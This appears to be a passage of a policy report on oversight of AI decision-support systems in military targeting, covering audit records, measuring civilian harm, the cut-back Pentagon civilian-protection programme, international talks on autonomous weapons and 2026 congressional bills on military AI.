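The American military could not say whether it had used AI in the strike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi. Blanchard and Bruun note that states in the talks on autonomous weapons already broadly accept audit trails and procedures for investigating harm, and that both would suit decision-support systems. According to Just Security, Senator Mark Kelly's bill would require the Pentagon to keep records of targeting decisions, but the bills specify little about what those records must contain.

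A useful record would include what was on the officer's screen, the age of the data, the software version and cut-off, which files the officer opened and for how long, and the decision with its reason. The software could log everything but the reason automatically, so keeping the record would take officers little time.

An officer who looked carefully but was misled by a bad record will want the log as proof of that care. Some officers will still fear that prosecutors could use the log against them, and that this fear will make them timid, but the log is a greater risk to the superiors who decided how many proposals each officer would face.

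Inspectors could use the same records to find out whether a force was following its other rules in substance.

| Remedy | What the records would show if it were only nominal |
|---|---|
| Protected time | Proposals stay open for the full period, but officers open no files |
| Access to sources | Officers rarely use the links, or every link leads to the same database entry |
| Authority to refuse | Superiors reverse nearly every refusal, and planted errors get through |
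| Legal review | The version or cut-off in use differs from the one that lawyers approved |
| Civilian-harm staff | Planners consult them after approval, or their advice never changes a strike |
| Comparing expected and actual harm | Most strikes have no figure for actual deaths, or the estimates never change |

Officers would learn from the comparison in the last row how wrong their casualty estimates were, which American and Israeli officers usually did not learn. Dorsey treats assessment after an attack as part of precaution because its results should inform the next attack.

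Suppose officers predicted an average of two civilian deaths per strike across 1,000 strikes. Investigators examine 50 of the strikes, chosen at random, and count 200 civilian deaths where the officers had predicted 100. The estimates are about half what they should be, so in practice a casualty threshold of 10 works like one of 20. At 40 hours per strike, the investigation would take one person roughly a year.

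The Pentagon has called such measurement generally impractical, and investigators often can't reach the site. But they can still use drone footage, hospital lists and the work of groups such as Airwars. A purely random sample might miss the one house where 50 relatives had gathered, so investigators should examine a larger share of the strikes in crowded districts. They should also include strikes that don't look suspicious, to learn how often those killed civilians.

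AI could do some of the work of comparing predicted with actual deaths. *Beyond Targeting*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), argues that decision-support software can help with nearly any military process that repeatedly turns large volumes of varied data into decisions. This comparison is one such process. A force that uses software to propose targets in minutes could use similar tools to match its strike log against reports of deaths.

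### The American civilian-protection programme

In 2022 the Pentagon adopted the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan, which was meant to help commanders understand where civilians were, reduce the danger to them, investigate harm and apply the lessons to later operations. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* traces the plan to a demand from Congress in 2018, during Donald Trump's first term. Congress later wrote the plan's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence into law, according to a letter from Senator Warren's office.

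The programme still exists in law but has largely ended in practice. After Trump returned to office, his administration tried to close the centre, but a defence official told the magazine that this required Congress to repeal the law. The centre still lost most of its staff during 2025. Just Security finds that the programme's legal and policy framework remains in place but that its resources have shrunk drastically. The Pentagon can therefore still cite a centre and a policy when asked how it protects civilians, just as it can cite an officer's approval of a strike.

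David Deptula, the retired general who had criticised the zero-casualty limits, doubts that a system built for counter-insurgency would help much in a war with a power such as China, because of the pace and scale of the fighting. The plan's drafters said it would also suit large wars. The war with Iran gives their view some support, because it was a fast campaign against a state and staff could still have checked fixed targets beforehand. Deptula's objection is stronger for targets that appear during the fighting.

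The savings were small for a department with nearly three million personnel, since the centre was small even before the cuts. The protection the Pentagon lost is harder to estimate, because advisers can help only if commanders listen to them. Warren's office argued in its letter that a strike in May 2023, when the programme was running, suggested that the department might still suffer from "deadly confirmation bias" and resist information from outside.

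### Talks and policies written for autonomous weapons

The main international talks on autonomous weapons take place in Geneva, in a UN group of government experts established in 2016. Its mandate covers only these weapons, and so excludes software that proposes a target to an officer. When Blanchard and Bruun wrote in June 2025, no multilateral forum was dedicated to decision-support systems. They set out three options for states.

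States could add decision-support systems to the talks on autonomous weapons and draw on a decade of work on how people supervise machines. But those talks have deliberately avoided focusing on any one technology, and some definitions of an autonomous weapon include landmines, so the talks have paid less attention to training data and surveillance. Delegates would also have to choose between covering only the software most like a weapon and widening the agenda until the discussion became superficial.

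A separate process could cover the whole subject. It would take years and require money and new expertise. The two sets of rules might also contradict each other, because the same system can be a weapon or an advisory tool depending on how a force sets it up.

States could instead address decision-support systems only in general statements on military AI, such as those made at the international summits on responsible military AI that began in 2023. This is the easiest option, but it is unlikely to produce detailed measures.

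Blanchard and Bruun do not choose between these options. They recommend that states consider a dedicated process, draw on the talks about autonomous weapons and commission research on what those talks left out. *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* (Dorsey and Bo, 2025) presses governments, armed forces and engineers to look beyond autonomous weapons. Dorsey and Bo argue that people have wrongly assumed decision-support systems are harmless because a human makes the decision. Dorsey suggests the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee as one place for the discussion.

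A treaty that left out decision-support systems altogether could encourage nominal oversight. If it restricted weapons that attack without human intervention but set no standard for the intervention, the easiest way to comply would be to add a person who presses a button. States could avoid this in any of the three ways, provided that they defined what the person must be able to see and do.

Militaries usually object to new international rules on the grounds that rivals will ignore them and gain speed. This is a serious objection to a ban, but a weaker one to rules on records, evidence and time, because states already have to take feasible precautions under the Protocol or customary law. The new rules would mainly settle how a state shows that it has done so. If a state endorsed such principles but never published a rejection rate or an error rate, outsiders would have little reason to believe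 it.

National policies have a similar gap. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012, was written for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The House of Representatives' draft of the defence act for 2027 would make the Pentagon extend the policy to AI used in planning operations, developing targets, matching weapons to targets and recommending attacks. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, called this a "big change" in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. He said that conventional planning has built-in checks and balances because it involves many people with different expertise, whereas an AI system's reasoning is almost impossible to follow.

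British and NATO policies cover AI that advises as well as AI that controls weapons. Britain's Ministry of Defence has five ethical principles for military AI, including human-centricity, understanding and reliability, and its Joint Service Publication 936 turns them into requirements for each stage of a system's life. NATO's AI strategy commits its members to principles such as human responsibility and traceability. Traceability would help an officer who is given only a score. But none of these principles sets a minimum review time or a limit on how many proposals one person may handle, so a force could endorse them all and still give its reviewers 20 seconds per proposal.

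### What Congress proposed in 2026

In May and June 2026, senators introduced six bills on military AI, shortly before the Senate Armed Services Committee drafted its version of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law on defence policy. The committee's draft borrowed from several of them. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) reported in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that one contributor, Senator Kelly, added a provision to keep lethal force under human authority. Just Security compared the Senate and House drafts that summer.

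| Subject | Senate committee's draft | House draft |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Autonomous weapons and AI used in targeting | Adds software that recommends or materially influences decisions on force to Directive 3000.09 |
| Human role | Commanders or operators can supervise, intervene and stop the system; two levels of required judgement according to risk | The revised policy must cover human responsibility and intervention |
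| Training | Operators learn to question, override and disengage AI | The revised policy must cover training |
| Testing | Realistic tests, and reviews during design and before fielding | The revised policy must cover testing |
| Records | A collection of incidents and failures | A programme for reporting incidents and vulnerabilities; rules on auditing and tracing |

The Senate draft would also ban the use of AI to launch nuclear weapons or carry out some domestic surveillance, and would ban autonomous weapons from using lethal force without appropriate human judgement. Unlike Slotkin's bill, it allows no waiver for autonomous weapons.

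Its test of "ultimate human responsibility" matters most for a reviewer. The commander or operator must be able to supervise, intervene in or stop the system's use of force, ensure that it complies with the law, and understand the operational context. B. would have met the first condition, because he could have rejected any name on the list. By his own account he knew almost nothing about the men he approved, so whether he would have met the others depends on how the Pentagon interpreted them. If it required only that an officer be able to press "reject", the whole test would be a formality.

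None of the six bills specifies how much time, information or independence a reviewer needs. Just Security also notes that they focus on the final decision and largely ignore the earlier use of software to nominate people as targets or study their movements. The bills don't require the Pentagon to assess the danger to civilians before it fields an AI system, and few would make it record civilian harm or cases where officers relied too heavily on AI. They also don't address the pace of operations. Airwars counted 17,000 targets in 40 days of the American and Israeli war with Iran, or about 425 a day.

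The US military tends to resist any limit on pace, but Congress could improve review without setting one by requiring a minimum number of reviewer hours per target, adjusted for the kind of target. A commander who wanted twice as many targets would then need twice as many reviewers, and would have to ask for them before the war. The rule would need an exception for forces under attack, and counting how often commanders used it would show whether it had become routine.

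Bill Bender, a retired general who was the Air Force's chief information officer, thinks AI in targeting "begs for legislative oversight, at a minimum". He worries that Congress will be slow to loosen its restrictions as the technology improves. Legislators could tie each restriction to a measurement. If tests showed that a new version proposed half as many wrong targets, the law could allow shorter reviews, then require longer ones again if the error rate rose. This would also give armed forces a reason to measure errors.

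Witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September warned that human approval may not be enough to keep control of decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). In October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* called for robust safeguards in the defence act.

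Cooper and Burke (2026) recorded in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* that by the middle of that month the full House had passed its version, while the Senate's was still the committee's draft. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), a bill dated 8 December, provides for a joint explanatory statement, which usually means that negotiators from both chambers have agreed on a text. Negotiators can drop or rewrite provisions from either draft, and no provision binds the Pentagon until the bill becomes law.

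Congress can also demand answers without passing a law. *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, November 2026) proposes that Congress question defence officials about how they use AI in targeting and what protects civilians. Hegseth's assurance that humans make the decisions would be a poor answer, because the critics mostly accept that a person approves each strike. Members could ask how many proposals reviewers rejected on the first day of the war with Iran, how long they spent on each, and when anyone had last checked the records behind them. If the Pentagon kept logs, it could use them to answer.
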